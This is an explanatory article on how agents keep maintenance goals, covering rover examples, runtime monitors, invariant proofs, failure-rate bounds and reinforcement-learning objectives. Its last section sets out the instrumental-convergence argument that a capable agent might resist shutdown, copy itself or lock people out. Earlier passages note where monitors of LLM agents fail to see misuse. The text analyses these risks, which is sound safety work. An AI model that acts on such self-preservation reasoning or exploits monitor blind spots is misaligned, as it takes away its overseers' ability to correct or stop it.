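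One maintenance goal can also protect another. Harland and colleagues describe a variation in which the rover needs free memory to recharge. A second maintenance goal monitors memory once the charge falls below 50%. If memory runs short, the rover suspends its exploration and may then recharge before its charge falls to the usual limit of 30%.

Harland and colleagues also consider letting the rover break a maintenance condition temporarily. If it has one measurement left and expects to finish with 27% charge, it could take the measurement and recharge afterwards. This is reasonable because the 30% limit includes a reserve, but it would not be reasonable to break a condition that the agent can't restore, such as the secrecy of a password. The program represents both only as conditions that can be true or false, so the designer has to specify which ones the agent may break. Harland and colleagues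 leave open how an agent should set such priorities.

If an agent cannot reach an achievement goal without breaking a condition it must maintain, it has to drop the achievement goal or settle for less, for example by visiting one rock instead of two.

### What progress can mean

An agent choosing between goals may benefit from an estimate of how far along each one is. Harland and colleagues define two such measures for maintenance goals. "Permanent completeness" is how close the goal is to no longer being needed. "Recovery completeness" is how close the agent is to restoring the condition after a failure, or to averting a predicted one.

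The rover's charge goal applies while it has important rocks to study. It starts the day with two places to visit, a rock and a canyon, so after the rock its charge goal is 50% permanently complete. Then it finds four rocks worth studying in the canyon, so it has studied one rock out of five and the figure drops to 20%. Even a rough estimate can be useful, because if the rover has already had to recharge once by the halfway point, it may decide to drive more slowly.

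Recovery completeness falls to 0% when the condition fails and returns to 100% when the agent has restored it. In between, the program can estimate it from the resources that the repair has used and still needs:

used ÷ (used + still needed)

Measured by time, a recharge that has taken 30 minutes and needs another 90 is 25% complete. If a repair uses several resources, the program averages their completion percentages.

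Neither measure shows how well the agent has kept the condition true. A rover that has let its charge drop below the limit ten times has the same 100% recovery completeness as one that never has, provided both are above it now. For a goal that has no end, permanent completeness stays at 0% however well the agent does, so the share of time that the condition has held is more informative.

### Failures that the agent doesn't notice

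All these programs respond to the agent's beliefs, so they don't react to a failure the agent doesn't notice, such as a flat battery when the gauge is faulty.

Programs also differ in what they do when the agent doesn't know whether the condition holds. The rule of van Riemsdijk and colleagues activates the goal when the agent believes that f is false. The Jason pattern responds when the agent no longer believes that f is true. Suppose a robot has to keep a door shut and believes that the door is shut only while its camera shows this. If the camera fails, the robot loses the belief, and the Jason pattern makes it try to shut the door. Under the other rule, the robot does nothing because it doesn't believe that the door is open. The Jason pattern is safer here, although it causes some false alarms. It wouldn't help if the museum robot's gauge stuck at 60%, because that robot would keep believing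 that its battery is charged.

Adding a query goal, the goal of finding out whether f is true, may not make the agent check f. In the scheme of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a query goal succeeds as soon as the agent has any belief about f. An agent that already believes there is no intruder in the network would drop the goal at once, without looking. To make it look again, the programmer has to give the belief an expiry date.

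## Whether indefinite maintenance can be certified

An agent can follow every rule in its program and still let a condition fail, so people who depend on it may want evidence that it will keep the condition true for as long as they need. How much evidence they can get depends partly on the formula that specifies the goal. Watching a run for a limited time can show whether some formulas are true, but others remain undecided however long anyone watches.

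### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite runs. If a program stops, they extend its run to an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", such as the battery being empty. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, such as the rover sampling the rock. Safety in this sense needn't involve danger. For example, they count a rule that a server handles requests in the order they arrive as a safety property.

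If a run violates a safety property, nothing after a certain point in the run can undo the violation. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, first published in 2001, call a finite beginning of a run a bad prefix if every continuation of it violates the property. For □f, which requires f to be true at every moment, the bad prefixes are the finite beginnings in which f is false at some moment, even if f is later restored.

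A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because the good thing it requires could still happen after any finite prefix. Both ◇f and □◇f are liveness properties. For □◇f, the good thing is f holding infinitely often, so no single event completes it.

Many properties have both a safety part and a liveness part. In "Keep the door shut until the relief guard arrives", the safety part is that the door doesn't open before the relief arrives, and the liveness part is that the relief does arrive. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property, though either may be trivial.

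An observer can only catch violations of the safety part of a maintenance goal. If a cleaner promises that a dirty room will always be clean again eventually, the safety part is trivial, so the client can never show that the cleaner has broken the promise. If the promise includes a two-day deadline, the client can show a violation once a room has stayed dirty for more than two days.

### What a finite observation can settle

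Suppose f has held throughout the first year of a run. It could hold forever, making □f true, or fail tomorrow, making □f false. No finite period of observation can therefore confirm □f, although a single failure refutes it. The reverse is true of ◇f, which is confirmed by one moment when f holds and can't be refuted by any amount of waiting.

| Goal | Can a finite observation confirm it? | Can a finite observation refute it? |
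|---|---|---|
| ◇f, eventually f | Yes, once f holds | No |
| □f, always f | No | Yes, once f fails |
| □◇f, always eventually f | No | No |
| f restored within k steps | No | Yes, once f has been false for k + 1 moments in a row |
| f until e | Yes, if e happens and f has held until then | Yes, if f fails before e happens |
| f for N steps | Yes, after N steps | Yes, once f fails |

Only goals of the form "f for N steps" are certain to be decided eventually. A goal of the form "f until e" is never decided if f keeps holding and e never happens.

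The same applies to targets for the share of time a condition must hold, since an operator can check one for a finished month but not for an endless run.

### What a monitor can report

A monitor is a program that reads a run as it happens and reports whether the run satisfies a formula. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three possible verdicts: "true" if every continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, "false" if none would, and "undecided" otherwise. One of its examples is a rule that a program must not start any threads, which are parallel strands of work, until it has finished initialising. The verdict begins as "undecided" and changes permanently to "false" if a thread starts first, or to "true" if initialisation finishes first.

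For □f, the monitor can only report "false" or "undecided", so its verdict after ten years without a failure is the same as on the first day. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that "undecided" is best understood as the absence of a truth value rather than a third one. Some researchers use a finer scale, such as one that *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes, in which the verdict on □f is "presumably true" as long as f hasn't failed. This is more informative, but it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence, since the verdict is the same after one second as after ten years.

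For some formulas, a monitor's verdict is always "undecided". Amjad and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged", which any finite record could go on to either satisfy or violate. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which 44% of the formulas were of this kind.

Researchers call a formula monitorable if a monitor could be useful for it, but they disagree about what that requires. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, requires that, whatever the observer has seen so far, some continuation would lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". A weaker definition requires only that at least one finite observation would lead to a verdict. The promise "the cleaner will come tomorrow, or the room will always be cleaned again eventually" meets only the weaker definition. If the cleaner comes tomorrow, the promise is kept, but otherwise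 no later observation can settle it.

□f is monitorable under both definitions, since a failure of f is always possible and would prove □f false. If f never fails, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents built on large language models (LLMs). *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded agent runs through a monitor. One rule allows an agent to take an irreversible action on an object only if someone has already approved that action for that object. This is a safety property, which the monitor can check at each step using the earlier steps. The study also examines whether existing security benchmarks contain enough information to test such rules, since a monitor can't check for approval if the record doesn't include approvals.

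The logic also limits what a monitor can check. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, ordinary temporal logic can express "a drift alarm goes off within k steps" but not a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window. Checking that limit requires counting, so the monitor needs a richer logic or a language that can do arithmetic.

### When nobody sees the violation

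So far, we have assumed that the observer can see whether f holds. That isn't a safe assumption for a goal such as "no unauthorised read of this database", because reading data doesn't change it, and copying a stolen backup disk leaves no entry in the database's own log.

Bollig studies this problem with small systems that send a signal at every step. At some point, a hidden error may occur. What the observer can learn depends on what happens to the signal:

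- If the signal continues unchanged, the observer can never tell that the error occurred.
- If the signal is missing at the moment of the error, an observer who counts the steps can tell at once.
- If the signal changes for good some time after the error, the observer eventually finds out, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

All three have counterparts in the database. The stolen backup disk leaves the log unchanged. An attacker who switches off logging for a minute leaves a gap. If an attacker offers the stolen records for sale, the owner may find out, possibly years later.

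Bollig calls a system diagnosable if an observer always eventually detects an error. If a database isn't diagnosable, its owner can't tell whether anyone has read it without permission, because the log would look the same either way. The owner can send reads through one logged service that also emits a regular signal, so that an attacker who disables the service leaves a gap in the signal. This doesn't help detect reads that bypass the service.

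LLM agents add a further difficulty. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out that a monitor can't see an LLM's full reasoning, only its outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to open any customer's record, but only to help that customer. If it opens a record for another purpose, the log entry may look exactly like a legitimate one.

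### Proving an invariant

An observer who already knows how a system works can conclude more from the same observations. In another of Bollig's examples, a system eventually sends either a success signal or an error signal, but never both. An observer who knows this and sees the success signal can conclude that the error will never occur. The finite observation confirms □f, but only given a premise about the system.

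Given enough premises, one can certify indefinite maintenance without observing the system. A condition is an invariant of a system if it holds in every state the system can reach. To prove this, one shows that the condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on this kind of argument.

Take the rover in the simulation by Wu and colleagues, where each move uses one unit of charge. The goal is that the rover never runs out of charge away from the depot. This condition alone isn't enough for the proof, because a rover 18 moves away with one unit left satisfies it now and breaks it on the next move. A stronger condition works, which is that the rover's charge is at least its distance from the depot:

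- At the start, the rover is at the depot, so its distance is zero and the condition holds.
- A move towards the depot lowers the charge and the distance by one each, so the condition still holds.
- A move away lowers the charge by one and raises the distance by one. The condition still holds if the rover makes such moves only when its charge exceeds its distance by at least two.
- Recharging raises the charge, and waiting changes nothing.

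The condition therefore always holds, and the rover can run out of charge only at the depot. This short proof covers an endless run, which no amount of observation could do. But it assumes that each move uses exactly one unit of charge and that nothing else drains the battery. If a cell fails, the proof still holds for the model, which no longer describes the rover.

Kupferman and Vardi show how to reduce any safety property to an invariant. They combine the model of the system with an automaton that recognises bad prefixes, and check that the combination never reaches a state in which the automaton has recognised one. A computer can check this by searching the reachable states, although large systems often have too many to search.

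A proof can also settle □◇f, which no observation can. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of liveness properties use a different argument, which typically relies on a quantity that can't fall forever. In the two-buffer example of Baral and colleagues, that quantity is the number of steps needed to empty the intake buffer, which falls by one with each undisturbed step. The argument fails when insertions never stop, because they can raise the number again.

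For the database, a team could model the server and try to prove that it releases a record only to someone with permission. If the server saves time by checking a stored copy of the permissions, it will still release a record after an administrator withdraws permission, until the copy is updated. The proof fails at that step, so the team learns about the flaw before anyone exploits it. Once they have fixed it, the proof's great advantage over a monitor is that it covers every read through the server, including reads that nobody would have noticed.

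The proof doesn't cover the backup disk, because the disk isn't in the model. It also doesn't help if an attacker logs in with a stolen password, since the server treats the attacker as a user who has permission. The proof assumes that the running software matches the model, so each update may require a new proof.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* considers it impractical to verify an LLM formally before deployment, because its reasoning is opaque. A designer can instead try to guarantee what the software around it allows. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that translates rules into logical formulas and restricts the LLM's output to follow them. If this mechanism works correctly and every action has to pass through it, the rules hold whatever the LLM would otherwise have done. The paper also reports that agents followed the rules in 100% of cases across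 several benchmarks, but this is a different kind of evidence from the guarantee, because it comes from a finite number of tests.

### Counting clean days

If nobody has an adequate model, the remaining evidence is the system's record. Suppose that the condition has the same probability p of failing each day, independently of other days. The probability of n days without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

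(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n days without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean month gives an upper bound of about one failure every ten days, and a clean year gives about one every four months. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per day takes about 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the required time increases to about 130 years.

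Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per day may be too high, since it gives a 31% chance of at least one failure in ten years. For any rate above zero, the chance of no failures falls towards zero as the period grows. A record without failures can put an upper limit on the rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero, which □f (f always holds) would need.

An operator can accumulate failure-free days faster by running many copies. A thousand databases on the same software accumulate 30,000 database-days in a month. But their failures may not be independent, because a flaw in the shared software could expose all of them on the day someone discovers it. In that case, a failure-free month for a thousand databases might provide little more evidence than a failure-free month for one.

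Unnoticed violations weaken the evidence further. If the owner notices only a fraction d of unauthorised reads, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). With d at 10%, the 82 years become about 820. If the owner would notice none of them, the clean record provides no evidence. A security team can estimate d by staging unauthorised reads and counting how many raise an alarm, but this only covers methods the team thought to try. Attackers also choose when to strike, so the assumption of a constant daily rate is doubtful.

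By the same calculation, a perfect score on a benchmark of 1,000 test tasks gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per task. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a day could therefore still break its rules 30 times a day. This bound assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the agent's real ones, which they wouldn't be if an attacker designed some of the real tasks.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that standard temporal logics treat a property as either satisfied or not, while for LLM agents, whose behaviour is partly random, safety is a matter of probability. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates this probability during a run. The monitor groups an agent's situations into a limited number of states and learns from recorded runs how likely each state is to lead to each other one. It raises an alert if the estimated chance of staying out of the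 unsafe states falls below a threshold. The alert can come before any rule is broken, which a monitor with only three verdicts usually can't manage. But an expert has to define the unsafe states in advance, and the estimates depend on the recorded runs, so an attack unlike any of them could get a high safety estimate.

### Certificates that expire

A certificate can also cover a limited period and require renewal, like a car's inspection certificate. Its claim then has the form "f for N steps", which people can check in full once the period is over. At the start of the period, the claim is still a prediction, so the inspector needs some reason to think that a system that passes today won't fail before the next inspection.

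The rover that checks its battery every five moves has such a reason, because its designer knows how far five moves can lower its margin. Each check is a small proof that starts from a fresh measurement. If a failed cell makes the model wrong, the next check will show it, though this helps only if the rover can still get home.

Expiry also makes neglect visible. If the inspectors stop coming, the certificate lapses, whereas an old proof looks the same whether or not anyone still checks that it fits the system. However, "someone will always renew the certificate" is itself a claim of the form □f, so nobody can confirm it by observation. (Whether a series of finite periods can replace a maintenance goal is a further question.)

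For the database, an inspector might issue a 90-day certificate after reviewing the permissions, trying known attacks and reading the log. The certificate's claim about the past 90 days is only as reliable as the log. Its claim about the next 90 days can't be based on a known limit like the rover's, because an attacker who discovers a new flaw can copy the records within minutes. Weekly inspections would reveal a leak sooner, if it left a trace, but the attacker may already have the records by then.

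## Maintenance tasks in reinforcement learning

Proofs and monitors start from a condition written as a formula. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead gives the agent a number after every step, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more of it. A designer who wants an agent to keep a condition true has to express this in rewards. There are several ways to do so, and they can favour different behaviour.

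### Rewards, returns and episodes

The algorithm searches for a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. It evaluates a policy by its expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onwards.

Many tasks come in episodes. A game of chess, for example, ends and nothing carries over to the next game. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give examples of continuing tasks, which have no such ending: routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre. All three have maintenance goals, or something close to them.

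In a continuing task, the sum of the rewards can be infinite. If an agent gets +1 for every step at which the data centre's temperature is right, a policy that always gets it right has an infinite return, but so does a policy that gets it right one step in a hundred. One remedy is to multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, so the sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. If the reward is +1 at every step, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Another remedy is to use the long-run average, which is the value that the average reward over the first n steps approaches as n grows. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), a theoretical paper on planning with an uncertain model, defines both of these and two undiscounted totals,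 one up to a fixed step and one over an endless run. It allows the endless total only for rewards that are never negative, since otherwise the sum may have no definite value.

### Three versions of pole balancing

A standard exercise in reinforcement learning is to balance a pole hinged to a cart. The agent pushes the cart along a track and fails if the pole tips past a given angle or the cart runs off the end. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write the goal as "always up", or □up.

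In pole balancing, a designer can treat each attempt as an episode that ends when the pole first falls, with a reward of +1 for every step before the fall. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps before the fall, so the agent learns to postpone it for as long as possible. If the agent instead got −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted return would be −1 whether the pole fell after ten steps or ten million, and it would have no reason to postpone a fall that it couldn't avoid.

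The designer can also treat the task as continuing, with the pole reset upright after each fall. The reward is −1 for each fall and zero otherwise. With discounting, a fall k steps ahead contributes −γᵏ to the return, so the agent learns to avoid falls, especially near ones. With average reward, the objective is the negative of the proportion of steps on which the pole falls, so only the long-run frequency of falls matters and any finite number of early falls has no effect.

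Suppose an early-fall controller always drops the pole after ten steps, because it has to test how heavy the pole is, and then never drops it again. A regular-fall controller drops the pole every 1,000 steps indefinitely.

| Version of the task | Early-fall controller | Regular-fall controller | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, +1 per step until the first fall | 10 | 1,000 | Regular-fall |
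| Discounted, γ = 0.99, −1 per fall | −0.90 | −0.00004 | Regular-fall |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9999, −1 per fall | −0.999 | −9.5 | Early-fall |
| Average reward, −1 per fall | 0 | −0.001 | Early-fall |

Under discounting, the preferred controller changes at a γ of about 0.9993. Which controller is better depends on whether the pole can be set up again after a fall. If it can't, the regular-fall controller gives a hundred times as much service, but if it can, the early-fall controller is better. The episodic version is thus closest to the strict reading □f, under which a single failure violates the goal, and average reward is closest to a target for the share of time that f holds.

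### What a discount factor leaves out

With a discount factor of 0.99, which is common, a loss 500 steps ahead counts for about 0.66% as much as an immediate one (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066). Suppose an agent maintains a pump. Skipping an inspection saves 1 unit of reward now but causes a breakdown that costs 100 units 500 steps later. At 0.99, the breakdown counts for only 0.66 units, so the best policy is to skip the inspection. At 0.999, it counts for about 61 units, so the best policy is to inspect.

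The designer also chooses the length of a step. With one-second steps, 500 steps last just over eight minutes, and with one-day steps they last more than a year.

A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance, after every step, that the task ends. That is a reasonable model of a task that could end at any moment. But if nobody intends to stop the task, the designer is in effect training the agent for one that lasts 100 steps on average.

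### Time limits in training

Training in simulation usually has a time limit. For example, the program might reset the robot to a starting position after 1,000 steps and begin a new episode, even if nothing has gone wrong, which gives the agent more varied experience. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the algorithm treats such a cut-off as a real ending.

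Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the expected return from there. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. When an episode really ends, no rewards follow, so the target is just the last reward.

Suppose an agent gets +1 for every step that the pole is up, γ is 0.99, and the agent never drops the pole. The true value of an upright pole is 100, and the update target is also 100, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Now suppose the program cuts off each episode after 200 steps and the algorithm treats the cutoff as a real ending. The target for the last step is then 1. The pole looks the same at step 200 as at step 100, so the algorithm averages two conflicting targets. If it has a single estimate for "upright", one update in 200 uses the wrong target,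 and the estimate settles at about 67. A discount factor of 0.985 without the cutoff would give about the same value, so the agent gives less weight to distant falls than the designer intended.

The repair is simple. At a cut-off, the algorithm keeps adding the discounted value of the next state, and it leaves this out only when the task itself ends, as when the robot falls. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They tested it on several simulated tasks:

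- On a small grid, an agent could reach a distant goal worth 50 or a nearer one worth 20, but each training episode lasted only three steps. The standard agent always went for the closest goal. With the repair, the agent learned to go for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is the best policy when there is no time limit.
- A one-legged robot called Hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps. With the repair, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.
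- In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, which then moved somewhere else, without end. Episodes of 50 steps were usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the repaired agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

These results come from simulations, and a million steps without a fall doesn't prove that the agent could continue indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues also note that the method needs reliable value estimates, so training has to start from sufficiently varied states. Still, the results are encouraging because they show that an agent can learn an open-ended task from short episodes if the algorithm doesn't treat the end of each episode as the end of the task.

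When a task has a fixed length, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains. This improved performance on many of 19 simulated control tasks. It also led the simulated robot Hopper to learn a "photo finish", in which it threw itself forward just before the 300-step limit to gain distance and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A toy problem in the same paper shows why this is optimal. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of +1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. With a known time limit, the best policy is to stay put until the last step and then jump.

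### Average reward and the defence of discounting

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted return is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. A theorem from the 1950s shows that such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Large problems have too many states for that, so agents use neural networks or other compact functions, which can represent only some policies. If one of those policies is better at balancing a pole that leans left and another is better at balancing one that leans right, neither is better than the other under this definition.

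To rank them, one can average the discounted return over states. Giving each state the weight of how often the policy visits it seems fair for an endless task, but then the discount factor drops out. If the expected reward per step is r̄ in the long run, the average discounted return is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

For any γ, this ranks policies exactly as r̄ does. So Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward directly.

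Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state instead of computing that average, so γ does affect their choices. In an example from the same paper, going left earns +1 on the first step and going right earns +2 on the fifth. An algorithm that compares discounted rewards goes left if γ is below about 0.84. If both routes then lead back to the start after the same number of steps, going right earns twice as much in the long run.

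Raising the discount factor γ far enough can make the optimal discounted policy also maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues acknowledge a theorem that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor above which this holds. But the critical factor depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

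Simulations support the worry about stability. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested four well-known algorithms on 15 continuing robot tasks. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the score in 53 of the 60 combinations, though some of the drops were tiny. Part of the problem is that the values are so large. With a reward of +1 per step, every good state has a value near 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and the network has to learn that large shared value accurately before it can pick out the small differences between states. Reward centering removes most of the shared value by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. It improved or preserved the performance of every algorithm in the study. Performance still fell at high discount factors, but much less sharply.

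Reward centering puts an average-reward idea inside a discounted algorithm, which seems a sensible compromise. The case for keeping the discount is partly mathematical. With discounting, the standard update is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two sets of value estimates closer together, so repeated updates settle on one answer. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that the standard update loses this property with average reward, so the theory needs extra assumptions about the environment. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which favours average reward for agents that never stop learning, also relies on such assumptions.

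Average-reward methods usually assume ergodicity, which means roughly that the effects of early decisions fade, so the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent started. This assumption suits a cleaning robot that goes round the same rooms every day. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends average reward particularly for tasks in which a good policy repeatedly visits the same states.

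Ergodicity fails if the condition cannot be restored once it is lost. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each day that a secret stays secret. The long-run average is zero whether the secret leaks tomorrow or in a hundred years. Average reward is therefore the same for a careless policy and a careful one if both leak eventually, whereas discounted return is higher for the policy that leaks later. For such conditions, discounting has an advantage beyond convenience.

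### Learning goals written in temporal logic

Some researchers give the agent a temporal logic formula instead of designing rewards. The agent must then maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Most learning algorithms still need rewards, so a program has to translate the formula into them.

A common method pairs the environment with an automaton that tracks the formula. For □f, the automaton needs only two states, "f has held so far" and "f has failed", and it enters the second one as soon as the run becomes a bad prefix. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ at every step before the first failure and nothing afterwards. If f first fails after K steps, the discounted return is

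(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹) = 1 − γᴷ

A run in which f never fails has a return of 1. As γ approaches 1, the return of any run that fails approaches 0, so the expected return approaches the probability that f never fails. But for a fixed γ, the translation is only approximate. With γ = 0.99, a run that fails after 500 steps has a return of 0.993, almost the same as a run that never fails.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on what any translation or algorithm can do. They consider algorithms that guarantee a policy that is probably close to the best possible, in every environment, after a number of steps that depends only on the number of states and actions and the accuracy demanded. Such an algorithm exists only for formulas whose truth can always be decided within a fixed finite number of steps. It exists for "f holds for 100 steps", but not for □f or ◇f.

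The proof uses pairs of environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. For example, suppose an agent must keep a secret from ever getting out and has two buttons. Each press usually does nothing, but with probability p it has a permanent effect. One button locks the secret away and the other releases it, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

Until something happens, the agent has no evidence for either button, so it can do no better than guess. The probability that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least

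N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

Reaching 90% confidence takes about 160 presses if p is 1 in 100, and about 1.6 million if p is 1 in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no fixed number of presses is enough. The rule of three for clean days uses the same reasoning.

A time limit removes the difficulty because rare events are unlikely to happen before it is reached. If p is 1 in a million and the secret only has to stay in for 100 steps, an agent that always presses the wrong button has about a 0.01% chance of failing, so pressing either button is close to optimal. If the run never ends, an agent that keeps pressing the wrong button is certain to release the secret eventually.

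Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on small simulated environments, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 in one of them. The number of steps an algorithm needed to learn a good policy rose steeply as p fell, illustrating the theorem.

The theorem leaves several options. An algorithm can report the best accuracy it can guarantee, though there may be none. If the designer knows something about the environment, such as the smallest probability that any event can have, a guarantee is possible. The designer can also use an approximation, such as the discounted translation above. Yang and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that objectives of that kind are learnable with a guarantee at any fixed setting. That guarantee would apply to the approximation, not to □f.

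Average reward has the same problem. Yang and colleagues point out that learning algorithms have no guarantees for it without further assumptions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) nevertheless applies average reward to omega-regular goals, a class of conditions on infinite runs that includes every formula of linear temporal logic. The paper objects to discounting partly because the solution then depends on where the agent is likely to start, which shouldn't matter in a task that never ends.

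Another line of work assumes that a planner already has an uncertain model of the environment and can only partly observe that environment. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that this problem is equivalent to a game against an opponent. For omega-regular goals in general, some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Simpler goals, including safety properties, have more efficient algorithms. Since these theorems are about planning, they show that some of the difficulty remains even when there is nothing left to learn.

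### What the episodic form gives up

Training in episodes is practical, and it can produce agents that need fewer resets. Wan and colleagues trained algorithms on simulated walking robots in two ways. In the continuing version, a robot that was about to fall returned to its starting position with a penalty of 10, and the task went on. In the episodic version, the algorithm counted rewards only up to that point. They then ran both sets of policies in the continuing task for 10,000 steps. With the soft actor-critic algorithm, the humanoid robot trained on the continuing version earned a reward of 8.0 per step and needed about 164 resets, while the one trained on episodes earned 6.2 per step and needed between one and two.

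The continuing agent had learned to accept falls in exchange for speed. If the designer wanted the robot to stay upright, the agent failed at maintenance because the penalty for falling was too low. In a follow-up experiment, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut this robot's resets from about 215 to 2, with almost no loss of speed. The effect was weaker or absent in some other combinations of robot and algorithm. Episodic training doesn't require choosing a penalty, because a fall ends the episode and the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. But the agent then never learns to weigh one failure against the long run, as someone who runs a service for years has to do.

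Resets also make the task easier. When Wan and colleagues removed them from five other robot tasks, none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs on three of the tasks. Bringing back occasional random resets helped a great deal. In one task, a robot had to stand up from the ground, and without resets it stayed stuck near the floor. In another, a swimming robot's angle drifted by about eight full turns, so the algorithm kept encountering values it had never seen. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic (2025)* looks further into why soft actor-critic does badly without resets and how to recover the lost performance.

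If the real task never ends, nobody may be there to provide resets. A robot that returns to its starting position whenever it is about to fall never practises getting up, yet most maintenance goals require restoring the condition after a failure as well as maintaining it. Wan and colleagues instead let the humanoid decide when to ask for a reset, and every algorithm did considerably worse.

Short episodes also exclude anything that takes a long time to develop. Suppose a rover trains on 200-step episodes, each with a new battery. Partial-episode bootstrapping extends the rover's value estimates past the cut-off, but those estimates come from states the rover has visited, all with a new battery, so it would learn to plan for an endless task as if the battery never wore out.

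## Thermostats, homeostats and the danger in standing goals

So far the problem has been agents that do too little, because they miss a failure or give too little weight to a distant one. Some researchers worry that a capable agent with an indefinite maintenance goal might instead do too much, for example by stopping people from switching it off. Yet a thermostat also has a standing goal, and nobody worries that it will resist being switched off.

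### From a standing goal to self-preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that picks the actions with the best expected results will try to prevent anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to get more computing power to improve its play. Its goal gives no weight to the people it might harm.

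In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. One of his examples, which is close to a maintenance goal, is a superintelligent agent that cares only about what happens in one small region of space. It would still have a reason to gather resources from elsewhere, because it could use them to build stronger defences around the region. If resources were easy enough to gather, it might continue indefinitely, even though each addition helped less than the one before.

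For a maintenance goal with condition f, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by predicting how likely each one makes it that f stays true.
2. Its predictions cover its own shutdown, people who might interfere with f, and future shortages.
3. It can act on these things, for example by copying itself to another computer, locking people out or stockpiling fuel.
4. f is more likely to stay true if the agent keeps running, the threats are gone and the reserves are large.
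5. Nothing else in the agent's goals or rules outweighs this benefit.

If all five are true, the agent will resist shutdown, remove threats and gather reserves, even without a fear of death or a desire for power. Nate Soares (2017) emphasises in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that such a system would only be following its programmers' instructions.

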